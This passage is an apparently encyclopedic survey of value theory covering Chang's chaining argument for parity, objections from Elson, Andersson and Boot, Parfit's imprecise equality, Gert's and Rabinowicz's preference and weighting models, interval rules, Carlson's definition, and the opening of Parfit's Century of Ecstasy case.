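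A rule of the same form for achievement and friendship would break the chain of lives. Life G contains one corrected star and Idris's life contains none, so the rule would leave them unranked, yet Idris's life would be better than G without the star. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where people can balance the relevant goods against each other. Lives seem to be such a case, at least at the bottom of the table, since almost everyone would give up one corrected star for a lifetime of friends. Chang and Raz disagree about whether the balancing still works at the top.

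A small change can also introduce a new good, as when a salary grows large enough to buy entry to a wealthy class. In the chain of lives, a first discovery might bring Marta recognition, which is a separate good. Chang suggests two repairs. The first gives the lower lives a feeble version of the new good, such as a colleague's thanks. The second builds two series, one improving Marta's life and the other worsening Idris's, until they reach a pair that is clearly comparable, and then works back from that pair to the original lives. She needs only one chain that works, because she is arguing that parity is possible, not that every hard comparison is a case of it.

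### Elson's charge that the chain is a sorites

A man with £1 is not rich. If a man is not rich, one more pound does not make him rich. Applying the second claim 999,999 times implies that a man with a million pounds is not rich. This is a sorites paradox, in which a long series of small steps leads from a truth to an obvious falsehood. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument is probably a sorites too.

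The millionaire argument fails because "rich" is vague, not because of its form. Chang points out that 0 is a natural number, that adding 1 to any natural number gives another, and that nobody objects to repeating that step any number of times. The chaining argument therefore depends on whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague in the same way.

Chang gives two reasons to think it is not indeterminate whether Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. The first, which she admits may not be decisive, is that vague adjectives such as "bald" apply in degrees, while two things seem either to be comparable or not. The second builds on her case that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". If all three relations definitely fail to hold between Mozart and Michelangelo, their comparability could be indeterminate only if a fourth relation might hold between them.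 Anyone who says it is indeterminate has therefore already conceded that parity is possible.

Elson replies to the second reason, which he thinks is compatible with vagueness lower down the series. He is willing to suppose that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart. He places the vagueness among the mediocre sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, where "less creative than Mozart" gradually stops applying. These sculptors are borderline cases of being worse than Mozart, and therefore of being comparable with him. If so, the difference principle would seem compelling even if it were false, just as it seems compelling that one pound cannot make a man rich. Chang's first reason, if decisive, would count against such borderline cases, but Elson does not discuss it.

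Perhaps, instead, the sculptors become incomparable with Mozart at an exact point in the series. In that case the chain is not a sorites, but it adds nothing, because the difference principle denies that any such point exists and so already contradicts the incomparabilist's view. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chain is certainly a fallacy. Everyone knows the first argument went wrong because they know that a millionaire is rich, but nobody has similar knowledge that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

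In her later essay on vagueness, Chang answers that "comparable" cannot be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable is vague. This is plausible, but it is hard to see how it counts against Elson's view. He holds that one of those relations, "less creative than Mozart", is vague, which makes "comparable" vague too. Chang could argue that comparing the mediocre sculptors with Mozart leaves resolutional remainder, so that a coin toss would not settle whether they are less creative than he is. But she would then have to defend that claim for every sculptor near the border, where it is less convincing than it is for Michelangelo.

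Chang's own view also needs a border. Somewhere in the table of lives, small changes in achievement mean that "Idris's life is better" stops being true and "the two lives are on a par" becomes true. If that border can be vague, the border between "better" and "incomparable" presumably can be too. Chang would likely answer that an evaluative difference disappears only at the second border. She accepts that a difference can gradually change its character, but finds it incredible that a slight change could eliminate one. Readers who share that reaction have a reason to accept the difference principle. Elson's explanation should make them less confident in the principle, because people also find it incredible that one extra pound could make a man rich.

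### Whether the principle assumes its conclusion

Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the difference principle may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. As Chang reports his reasoning, any difference between two things consists of small differences in single respects. So if no small difference can make a comparable pair incomparable, no large one can either.

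Chang replies that the existence of small differences does not settle the question, because incomparable things also differ in ways that divide into small parts. She also insists that the principle applies only to a limited set of cases, and that incomparability remains possible where people cannot balance the goods or where a change brings in a new good. To show that some cases do fall within the set, she asks readers to think of their own and offers Mozart and Michelangelo as hers. She says that describing any single case in full would be too onerous and would still be controversial.

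Chang's restrictions answer the complaint that the difference principle abolishes incomparability everywhere, but they do less to answer the complaint that it begs the question. An argument doesn't beg the question just because its premises together guarantee its conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument. Chang's does if someone undecided has no reason to accept the difference principle, and her main reason for accepting it is that it is hard to believe otherwise.

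Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, explains how a series of small steps could change the kind of comparison a judge has to make. He scores two careers on salary and working environment:

| Career | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is clearly worse than career B, because it pays less and is less comfortable. If C's salary rises one point at a time, C is still clearly worse at 2, 3, 4 and 5. At 6 it pays better than B, and a judge has to decide for the first time how much salary makes up for how much comfort. Incomparabilists say there may be no answer to that question. The judge did not have to answer it to make the easy comparison at the start, so that comparison is no evidence that an answer exists.

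Chang can meet this objection by starting the chain from something that is already better in one respect, as her restriction to balanced goods requires. Life G contains slightly more achievement than Idris's life. But Boot argues that a judge can simply ignore a slight advantage. Someone who prefers Idris's life to life G need not have weighed achievement against friendship, because one corrected star hardly matters. Boot calls the inference from such a comparison to a harder one the "insignificant amount fallacy". He also doubts that Talentlessi has even a slight advantage over Mozart. Music and sculpture are different forms of creativity, not respects in which one person can be more creative than another, and Talentlessi seems to be behind Mozart in every such respect. If so, Boot's first objection applies to Chang's own example, and careers or lives are better test cases than artists.

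Boot expects Chang to reply that the chain could start from a life whose advantage is modest but not negligible, such as life F. The catalogue took forty years, and colleagues do use it, if only for two years. If Idris's life is still better than F, a judge has weighed a real achievement against a lifetime of friendship. Boot answers that it may not be irrational to choose the life with the modest advantage, in which case the starting comparison is not secure. Alternatively, the modest advantage may matter so little next to the large one that the judge does not really have to weigh them. On either answer, a judge who finds it clear that Idris's life is better than F has learned nothing about A.

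The first answer is weak in this case, since most people would think that Idris's life is better for him than F would be. The second is harder to assess. If a judge can weigh two years' use of a catalogue against a lifetime of friends, it would be odd if the judge could not do the same with a more important catalogue or a discovery. Incomparabilists need to explain why weighing becomes impossible at some point in the sequence. But Chang also needs a reason to think that it never does, beyond the fact that each step is small.

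Boot's last objection is about which choices are reasonable. Near the bottom of the chain it would be a mistake to choose Marta's life over Idris's, but at the top either choice is reasonable. Some philosophers, including Raz, think that when either choice is reasonable and the options are not equally good, this is a sign that they are incomparable. To say that the lives must remain comparable throughout the chain is to assume that these philosophers are wrong. Boot adds that he wants only to undermine Chang's argument and does not claim to have proved that hard pairs are incomparable.

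### A difference with size but no direction

Even if the chaining argument succeeds, it shows only that some fourth relation exists. It does not describe the relation. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives a description based on evaluative differences. She asks two questions about the difference between two comparable things. Does it favour one of them? And is its size zero? ("Size" here does not imply that there is a unit in which anyone could measure it.)

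| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Chang thinks that parity can arise when two things are very different in quality and yet are "in the same neighbourhood" of overall value. A teacher may give a B to an original but undeveloped essay and to a careful but dull one. The grade places them in the same neighbourhood, though the teacher may not think they are equally good. She admits that neighbourhoods need more precise boundaries than a grade provides, since one B essay can be better than another.

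Unlike "better than", parity holds in both directions, so if Marta's life is on a par with Idris's, then his is on a par with hers. Unlike equality, parity never holds between a thing and itself. It is also not transitive. Marta's life with an extra happy summer may be on a par with Idris's, and Idris's may be on a par with Marta's life without that summer, but her life is better with the summer than without it.

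Parity also undermines the rule that if one life is no worse than another in any respect, and better in one, then it is better overall. Suppose that a legal career pays more than another career and is on a par with it in every other respect. The legal career is then no worse in any respect, but on Chang's view it does not follow that it is better overall. The extra salary may be too small to outweigh the other differences, even though none of them makes the other career better in any respect.

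It is easier to accept this pattern than to understand what the "size" of an undirected difference is. Marta's and Idris's lives certainly differ in many ways, but incomparabilists can say that too. Chang needs the differences to combine into a single overall difference in how good the lives are, and the chaining argument is her main reason for believing that they do. (Joshua Gert and others have tried to define parity by means of more familiar notions.)

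### What parity gives a chooser

Suppose a young woman can choose between Marta's life and Idris's. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) argues that practical reason still applies to choices like hers if the options are on a par. Chang believes that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If the two lives are incomparable, the young woman cannot reach a reasoned conclusion about how they are related. If they are on a par, she can, so she is still choosing within the bounds of reason.

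*Hard Choices* develops this contrast by distinguishing two ways of selecting without a deciding reason. A person who *picks* has concluded that two options are equally good and takes either, as she might with two identical tins on a shelf. A person who *plumps* goes for one without having concluded how the options compare. Chang's example is the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's story who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother, and for whom, in Sartre's view, no reasons exist before he chooses. Chang thinks that picking is rational and plumping is not. Since people choose careers and partners as rational agents, she concludes that the options in such choices are not usually incomparable.

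Raz disagrees that incomparability puts a choice beyond reason. On his view, reason identifies the *eligible* options, those it permits a person to choose, and her will decides among them. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and she wants the pear. Raz denies that her wanting the pear is a reason that makes it better, but holds that it can make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that the want either mattered to the choice from the start or did not. If it did, Raz already counted it when he judged the fruits incomparable and is now counting it twice. If it did not, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one.

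Her own account also gives the will a role. She distinguishes *given* reasons, which a person finds, from *will-based* reasons, which a person creates. The young woman's given reasons include the value of discovery and the value of friendship. If they leave the two lives on a par, she can commit herself to discovery, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause, and so create a new reason to choose Marta's life. She may then have most reason to choose it.

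Unlike a promise, such a commitment needs no one to receive it, and the young woman can later withdraw it on her own. Chang allows will-based reasons to settle matters only when given reasons are on a par, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. The young woman can also *drift* into astronomy without committing to it, because it is the safer path or because it will please her parents. Chang counts drifting as rational too, since it does not go against the woman's given reasons, but thinks that people make themselves into the particular agents they are by committing.

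The small-improvement argument implies that, on this account, a commitment can settle the choice only if it creates a fairly weighty reason, or one that counts in some special way. If an extra happy summer does not make Marta's life better than Idris's, a reason worth about as much as that summer will not settle the choice either. Chang says only that a commitment *may* give a person most reason to choose one option.

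The freedom to commit can also lead to losses. Suppose someone turns down a job in investment banking for a career in interior design, and the two are on a par. The next day she is offered the same banking job without its annual bonus, and this too is on a par with the design career. If she takes it, she ends up with a worse job than the one she turned down. Boot reports that in 2005, to prevent such losses, Chang made the permissibility of choices between options on a par depend on a person's other choices. In her later essay, Chang accepts the losses as a consequence of being able to change direction in life. A commitment can still prevent them, because if the person commits herself to design, the design career may become better for her than either banking job. A defender of the vagueness account, by contrast, must say that a person who accepts such a loss has made a mistake somewhere.

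Boot doubts that parity gives a chooser anything that incomparability did not already allow. If two options are on a par, neither is better, so she may choose either. They are also not equally good, so the choice is not a matter of indifference. Both points also hold for two eligible options that Raz would call incomparable. In both cases the choice falls to her will, and Boot thinks it is only partly justified, because her reasons for one life do not outweigh her reasons for the other.

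Chang answers that "not worse" can be a conclusion we reach by reasoning about two options, or it can merely reflect that our reasoning has led to no conclusion. She thinks only the first justifies a choice. Boot finds it unclear why this difference should matter to the person choosing. In either case, the young woman knows that Marta's life contains more achievement, that Idris's contains more friendship, and that neither is worse overall, and she can choose for the sake of either good.

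Incomparabilists could also accept that a person can create a reason by committing herself, and say that she may do so whenever her given reasons do not settle the choice, whether or not the options are comparable. To limit commitment to cases of parity, Chang would have to explain why a new reason can combine with given reasons that are on a par but not with given reasons that are incomparable. She could begin by arguing that a new reason can change the result of a comparison only if the options can be compared. But Raz could reply that a large enough improvement to either of two incomparable careers makes it the better one, so new reasons can decide between options that were incomparable before.

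## The writer and the doctor as imprecisely equal lives

Chang was not the first to think that lives can be comparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Derek Parfit had a similar idea in the 1980s and later returned to it with an example about careers. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares three ways in which a person's life might go and makes these judgments:

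- Being a fairly successful writer would not be worse than being a doctor.
- Being a doctor would not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer.
- Being a fairly successful writer *would* be worse than being a slightly more successful writer.

If "not worse than" were transitive, the two judgments about the doctor would imply that the fairly successful writer is no worse off than the more successful one. She is worse off, so the relation is not transitive.

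People expect "not worse than" to be transitive because "not shorter than" is. A person who is not shorter than another is at least as tall, and "at least as tall as" is transitive. Lives would work the same way if completeness were true, since a life that was not worse than another would be better or equally good. Parfit thinks that a life can be not worse than another without being at least as good as it. On his view, "better than" is still transitive.

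Parfit calls the writer's life and the doctor's *imprecisely equally good*. Two things stand in this relation when neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than only one of them. The more successful writer's life is such a third thing, because it is better than the first writer's life but not better than the doctor's. Parfit expects this to happen most often when the third thing resembles one of the pair more than the other. It cannot happen with precisely equal lives, since anything better than one is also better than the other.

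Taken literally, the definition also fits incomparable lives. Parfit argues that imprecisely equal things are comparable, using a kind of case he credits to Chang. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein was clearly a greater genius than many bad composers. Parfit concludes that Einstein and Bach can be compared, though someone asked which was the greater genius may at first think that scientists and composers cannot be. He thinks the two men were most plausibly imprecisely equal.

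An incomparabilist can accept everything here except the conclusion, since two incomparable things can each be better than a third. Parfit needs a further argument to get from the easy comparisons to the hard one, and Chang's chaining argument is an attempt to provide one.

### The poets and the novelist

Parfit called his earlier version of the relation "rough equality" in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of the case, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were equally good, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist. Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist, so he called the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal.

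James Griffin also wrote of rough equality, in his 1986 book *Well-Being*. According to Chang, Griffin thought that people should treat roughly equal options as they treat equally good ones, while Parfit thought that they should treat them as they treat incomparable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Griffin among the philosophers who explain apparent incommensurability by vagueness, an explanation Parfit did not give.

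The phrase "roughly equal" is a little unfortunate, because it usually suggests a small difference or an unimportant choice. The Second Poet is roughly equal to the First in this everyday sense, even though he is plainly better. The writer's and the doctor's lives, by contrast, differ enormously, and choosing between them matters a great deal.

Chang interprets rough equality as a case where one thing *is* better, but by no specifiable amount. This does not fit Parfit's later definition, on which neither of two imprecisely equal things is better. Parfit also recognises imprecise betterness, and allows that either Einstein or Bach might have been imprecisely greater than the other, though he finds this less plausible than imprecise equality. A better reading of his text is that each of the familiar relations can be precise or imprecise. If so, Parfit is loosening one of the usual three relations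 more than adding a fourth.

### Imprecision without vagueness or ignorance

Parfit thinks that people reject imprecision because they picture goodness as a position on a line, which he calls the Linear Model. Suppose a doctor's life is better than a writer's, and we imagine a series of slightly worse versions of it until it is worse than the writer's. On the Linear Model, the doctor's life would at some point be precisely as good as the writer's. Parfit thinks that two such different lives could not be precisely equal, so he rejects the model.

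He accepts that some comparisons are precise. If two pains are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, the longer one may be twice as bad. But he denies that five minutes of ecstasy could be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. He also avoids saying that one life is better than another by some imprecise "amount" or "degree", since he thinks these words imply precision, and speaks only of differences. Chang, by contrast, thinks that the difference between two lives on a par has a size.

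Parfit also denies that imprecision comes from vague concepts or missing knowledge. He says it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". An epistemicist would deny this. But people who explain hard cases by vagueness could agree that the facts leave the matter open, as they do with borderline baldness. So Parfit's remark distinguishes imprecision from ignorance more clearly than from vagueness.

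His examples from outside ethics have the same limitation. He thinks that people may also get only imprecise answers when they compare the simplicity of two theories, the untidiness of two rooms or the difficulty of climbing two mountains. These examples make imprecision less mysterious, since it would not be limited to value. But "untidy" seems vague in the same way as "clever" in Kamp's example of Smith and Jones, so anyone who uses vagueness to explain the comparison of careers will explain the comparison of rooms the same way.

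Parfit allows for a zone between pairs that are imprecisely equal and pairs in which one thing is better, where it is indeterminate which relation holds. He must therefore reject Broome's collapsing principle, which implies that any range of incommensurability has sharp edges. This is not a serious problem for his view, given the counterexamples to the principle.

### Preferences that a person must have and preferences that she may have

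Parfit says little about what it is for neither life to be better. Joshua Gert offered an answer in 2004. He built on an idea that goes back to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, that one thing is better than another when people ought to prefer it. Gert pointed out that people may also prefer something when it isn't true that they ought to. Two people with the same information and standards can make different choices and both be rational.

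Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, simplified Gert's proposal and extended it to incomparable things. Applied to the writer's life and the doctor's, the definitions are:

| Relation between the lives | What a person may or must prefer |
|---|---|
| The writer's life is better | She must prefer the writer's life |
| They are equally good | She must be indifferent |
| They are on a par | She may prefer the writer's life, and she may instead prefer the doctor's |
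| They are incomparable | She must neither prefer one nor be indifferent |

Her reasons for the preference have to come from the lives themselves. If someone offered her money to prefer medicine, she might have a good reason to acquire that preference, but the doctor's life would be no better for it.

Gert's own definition of parity was stricter. It required every third option to relate in the same way to both members of the pair, so anything better than one would also be better than the other. Rabinowicz objects that this excludes the cases parity was meant to cover. If a trip to Australia is on a par with a trip to South America, a $100 discount on the Australian trip makes it better than it was but need not make it better than the South American one.

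He traces many cases of parity to weighting. The doctor's life may be better in some respects and the writer's in others, and several ways of weighing those respects may be equally justified. If one justified weighting favours the doctor and another favours the writer, it is permissible to prefer either life.

### Two goods and a range of weights

Suppose enjoyment and achievement are the only goods that matter, and we score lives on each from 0 upwards. The writer's life, A, scores 10 for enjoyment and 4 for achievement, or (10, 4). The doctor's life, B, scores (4, 10). A person may give enjoyment any weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6. A life's total is *w* times its enjoyment plus (1 − *w*) times its achievement. One life is better than another only if its total is higher at every permissible weight.

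| Life | Enjoyment, achievement | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the writer | (10, 4) | 6.4 | 7 | 7.6 |
| B, the doctor | (4, 10) | 7.6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| A+, the writer with slightly more enjoyment | (10.5, 4) | 6.6 | 7.25 | 7.9 |
| A*, the writer with much more enjoyment | (13, 4) | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

A person who gives enjoyment a weight of 0.6 prefers A, and one who gives it 0.4 prefers B. Both weights are permissible, so the lives are on a par. A+ is better than A at every weight, but it scores lower than B at 0.4 (6.6 against 7.6). These results match Parfit's three judgments that A is not worse than B, B is not worse than A+, and A is worse than A+.

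The writer's life is better than B at every weight if her enjoyment is above 13. At exactly 13, the two lives are equally good at a weight of 0.4, which is the weight least favourable to the writer's life, and hers is better at all other weights. B is better at every weight if the writer's enjoyment is below 8. Between 8 and 13, neither life is better.

The width of this gap depends on the range of permissible weights. If only weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are allowed, the gap shrinks to roughly 8.9 to 11.3. If 0.5 is the only permissible weight, the gap closes, A and B are exactly equal, and any improvement to either would make it the better life. If every weight from 0 to 1 were permissible, no amount of enjoyment could make the writer's life better than B, since a person could give enjoyment no weight.

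The numbers only show how the pattern can arise from a range of reasonable trade-offs. Parfit would rightly distrust them as measurements.

The same table could represent vagueness. If the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are sharpenings of "good for the person who lives it", A is better on some and worse on others, so it is indeterminate which life is better. Rabinowicz warns against confusing the two accounts. On his, it is plainly false that A is better and plainly true that the lives are on a par. The accounts also differ on the statement "either one life is better or they are exactly equally good", which is true on every sharpening but false if the lives are on a par. The small-improvement test can't decide between them, because on either account A+ beats B at some weights but not all.

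Someone could hold both views, and Rabinowicz has developed a combined model elsewhere. Suppose it is indeterminate whether 0.38 is a permissible weight for enjoyment. A writer's life at (13.5, 4) is better than B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 but worse at 0.38, so it is indeterminate whether that life is better than B. The combined view would therefore have the blurred edges that Parfit wanted.

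The weights also help to explain losses like that of the person who turned down a banking job and later took it without its bonus. A woman who turns down A+ for B and later gives up B for A ends up with a worse life than she could have had. She prefers B to A+ only if she gives enjoyment a weight below 0.48, and with that weight she also prefers B to A. She therefore suffers the loss only if her weighting changes between the two choices. Chang reports that Gert adds a separate consistency requirement to prevent such losses.

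### Objections to defining parity by preference

Gert hoped that his account would remove the need for a fourth relation, but Chang argues that it does not. Gert defines "better", "worse" and "equally good" in terms of mistakes in choice, and then defines parity in the same terms, so parity seems to have the same standing as the other three relations.

Chang also thinks that Gert's definition fits too many pairs. Choosing either of two incomparable lives is no mistake, and this can remain so after a small improvement to one, so the definition does not distinguish parity from incomparability. Rabinowicz can distinguish them because he thinks a person must have *no* preference between incomparable lives. She might still have to choose one, but a choice made without resolving the conflict of reasons does not reveal a preference in his sense.

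He admits, though, that it is hard to find cases where reason forbids a preference. His best candidate is Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi camp who has to choose which of her two children will live. Perhaps she ought not to decide by weighing reasons for and against each child, but that prohibition seems to be moral, and a moral prohibition does not show how two things compare in value. No such prohibition seems to apply to a student weighing writing against medicine, which suggests that incomparability will be rare among ordinary careers if Rabinowicz's original account is right.

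Chang also objects to Gert's definition of "better" as "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". Some philosophers, known as satisficers, think a person may settle for a life that is good enough even if she knows another would be better. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to be contradicting themselves, as they would be if Gert's definition were correct. More broadly, Chang thinks that how two things compare and how a person should respond to them are separate questions.

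Rabinowicz has since moved in a direction that helps with this objection. In his original model, a preference was a disposition to make a choice based on reasons. In the revised one, a person favours each life separately, to some degree, and prefers whichever she favours more. A satisficer can favour the better life more and still settle for the other. The change has two further advantages:

- **It covers lives that nobody can choose.** Marta and Idris are dead, so a disposition to choose between their lives makes little sense, but people can still favour one life more than the other.
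- **It explains why "better than" is transitive.** In the original model, this depended on a norm that rational preferences should be transitive. Most philosophers think instead that transitivity is part of what "better" means. In the revised model it comes from the meaning of "greater", since preferring is favouring to a greater degree.

The revised model also makes examples of incomparability easier to find, since two things may call for attitudes so different that neither is favoured more. Rabinowicz's example is the different kinds of admiration people owe to Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa.

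A different worry is that a woman who prefers the writer's life seems to think her reasons for it are stronger, so it is unclear how she can also judge that it is not better. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, discusses this objection to Rabinowicz's account. Rabinowicz replies that she can treat her own weighting as optional. She gives enjoyment a weight of 0.6, which puts the writer's life ahead, and recognises that someone who gives it 0.4 is making no mistake. This seems right, and people do talk this way about careers. But the reply requires her to see her weighting as partly up to her, and some people are convinced that theirs is the correct one.

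Johan Gustafsson objects that Rabinowicz treats value and preference differently. *Value and Preference Relations* (Rossi 2015) explains that Gustafsson thinks every value relation has a corresponding preference relation. Preferring corresponds to "better" and indifference to "equally good", but nothing on Rabinowicz's list corresponds to parity. Gustafsson notes that if the argument for parity shows that there is a fourth value relation, the same argument applied to preferences should show that there is a fourth preference relation. On his analysis, two lives are on a par when a person is required to hold them in "preferential parity".

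Anyone who relies on the small-improvement argument will find the parallel hard to dismiss, since the argument was originally about preferences. But many people wholeheartedly prefer writing to medicine without thinking that the doctor's life is worse. Gustafsson's analysis seems to imply that these people have the wrong attitude if the lives are on a par, because preferential parity is then required. Gustafsson claims that his analysis can still account for the thought behind Rabinowicz's analysis, but Rossi is not convinced by his arguments.

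### Why a range of values is not enough

Since a person may value the writer's life more or less highly, Gert gave each life an interval of values instead of a single number. On his rule, which Chang calls the Range Rule, one item is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. If the intervals overlap, neither item is better and the two are not equal.

In the two-good example, A's totals run from 6.4 to 7.6 and A+'s from 6.6 to 7.9. The intervals overlap, so the Range Rule implies that A+ is not better than A, even though A+ contains more enjoyment and just as much achievement.

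Chang gives two short proofs against the Range Rule. First, any life is as good as itself, so two lives with identical intervals must be equally good. But identical intervals overlap, and under the rule, lives with overlapping intervals are not equally good. Second, if two lives have overlapping intervals and we improve the one whose interval reaches at least as high as the other's, the rule requires its new interval to lie entirely above its old one, and so entirely above the other life's interval. No improvement to that life, however small, can therefore leave it on a par with the other.

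Rabinowicz gives his own counterexample to the Range Rule. Suppose *x* and *y* are on a par, and *x+* and *y+* are slight improvements on them. *x+* is better than *x* but not than *y*, and *y+* is better than *y* but not than *x*. On the Range Rule, the bottom of *x+*'s range must lie above the top of *x*'s, and the bottom of *y+*'s above the top of *y*'s. Whichever improved item has the higher bottom (or either, if they are level) then lies entirely above both *x* and *y*, so the rule makes it better than both, which contradicts the assumption that neither is.

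Chang then asks whether a better rule could save the intervals. She assumes that a rule must treat "better" and "worse" as mirror images, that "better than" is transitive, and that an item on a par with another can improve slightly without becoming better than it. Forty-six candidate rules are left after her first step. Transitivity and the mirror-image requirement reduce them to four, and the condition about small improvements eliminates three of those. She calls the survivor the Pareto Interval Rule:

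- One item is better if the top and the bottom of its interval are each at least as high as the other's and the intervals are not identical.
- Items with identical intervals are equally good.
- If one interval extends both above and below the other, the items are on a par.

But this rule has an odd consequence, which Chang calls pair dictatorship. Among any three items on a par with one another, there are two such that anything better than both is also better than the third. This is because the three items' intervals must be nested. Anything better than the items with the widest and narrowest intervals has a top at least as high as the widest one's and a bottom at least as high as the narrowest one's, so it is also better than the item in between.

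In Chang's counterexample, apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of apple and orange may be better than either alone but not better than pineapple, and the same may be true of the other two mixtures. If such a case is possible, no interval rule that meets her conditions can model parity. Gert has since proposed an improved interval model.

A similar case can arise for lives if we add friendship as a third good. Suppose a person may give half the weight to any one good and a quarter to each of the other two, or choose any weighting in between.

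| Life | Enjoyment, achievement, friendship | Half the weight on enjoyment | Half on achievement | Half on friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable life | (10, 4, 4) | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Accomplished life | (4, 10, 4) | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Sociable life | (4, 4, 10) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Enjoyable and accomplished life | (9, 9, 4) | 7.75 | 7.75 | 6.5 |

The life that combines enjoyment and achievement is better than the enjoyable life and better than the accomplished one, but it is not better than the sociable life, which beats it when friendship counts for half. Since the numbers are symmetrical, the other two combinations work the same way. So a range of permissible weightings allows what the Pareto Interval Rule forbids. (It takes three goods to do this. With two goods and a single range of weights, pair dictatorship always holds.)

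The rule gives the wrong results even with two goods. A and B both have totals from 6.4 to 7.6, so under the rule they are equally good and A+ is better than B. An interval gives the highest and lowest totals but not the weightings that produce them, and the parity between A and B depends on the weights that favour one counting against the other.

### Defining parity by what is better than what

Erik Carlson tries to define parity without mentioning preferences, weights or intervals. He dismisses Chang's idea of a difference that has a size but favours neither side, which Chang compares to the distance between London and Glasgow, the same in both directions. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) objects that distance belongs to a pair of cities and no city has more of it than another, whereas one life can have more goodness than another.

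His definition uses only "better than". It begins with a helper relation, "almost better than". One life is almost better than another if it is not better, but either everything better than it is also better than the other life, or everything worse than the other life is also worse than it. Two lives are on a par if neither is better and some third life is better than one of them and almost better than the other. (A third life that is worse than one and that the other is almost better than will also do.)

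The writer with 13 units of enjoyment, A*, is such a third life. A* is better than A at every weight. It is not better than B, because the two lives tie when enjoyment has a weight of 0.4. But any life that is better than A* at every weight is also better than B at every weight, so A* is almost better than B. By Carlson's definition, A and B are on a par.

The definition does not apply to every pair in which neither life is better. Suppose instead that one life is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much of both goods. A and B are then unranked, but no life is better than A and almost better than B. Any life that is better than A but not better than B has less than 10 units of achievement, so no amount of added enjoyment would make it better than B. The other ways of meeting the definition fail for similar reasons. When more of one good cannot make up for less of the other,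 Carlson's definition gives the result an incomparabilist would expect.

Carlson's definition of parity is clearer than Chang's account, but it does not show that any two lives are on a par. He says only that if parity exists, it can be defined this way. His argument that lives which satisfy the definition are always comparable relies on a strengthened version of Chang's chaining argument, and he grants that the whole case for parity may be considerably weaker without it.

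He also assumes, following Chang, that two comparable lives must be on a par if neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz counts fifteen relations, one for each combination of attitudes that a person might be permitted to take. The two-good example contains one that Chang's list omits. A person may prefer A* to B, or be indifferent if she gives enjoyment a weight of 0.4, but she may never prefer B. A* is therefore not better than B, because preferring it is optional. Nor are the two on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, because no permissible weighting favours B.

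## A century of ecstasy against an endless dull life

The writer and the doctor live for about the same number of years, but Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, describes a choice in which one of the lives never ends. In the Century of Ecstasy, a person lives another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, she lives forever, but her life is always barely worth living. Nothing in it is bad, and the only good things are "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland recorded background music). Parfit believes the Century would be better for him, and he would choose it. He expects many people to agree.

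Derek Parfit uses this choice as a one-person version of a puzzle about populations, which leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with superb lives. Philosophers have mostly worked on the population puzzle, but many of their arguments also apply to a single life.

### Adding up the days

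On one view of well-being, anyone who prefers the Century is making a mistake:

1. The Century of Ecstasy has great but finite value for the person.
2. Each day of the Drab Eternity has the same small value for her.
3. The total value of the Drab Eternity therefore grows without limit, and at some point it overtakes the Century.

If one day in the Century is worth 10,000 drab days, the Drab Eternity matches the Century's total value after a million years, with infinitely many years still to come. If the ecstasy were a thousand times better, this would take a billion years.

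Parfit accepts that every drab day would be worth living, but he denies that any number of them could be as good for him as the Century. He compares his view with Mill's claim that pleasures differ in quality. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that Mill's higher pleasures could only be greater pleasures, because any comparison of quality must in the end be one of quantity. Parfit answers that this would be true if the value of all pleasures lay on the same scale, but he denies that it does.

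This reply identifies the disputed assumption but does not refute it. His evidence against a single scale is his confidence that the Century is better. Someone who shares that confidence could keep the single scale and reject the second premise instead, by saying that each further drab day adds less than the one before.

### McTaggart's oyster and Crisp's

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted the adding-up argument. He compared a human life of a million years with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better if it lasted longer still (Kraut 2017, *Oysters and Experience Machines*).

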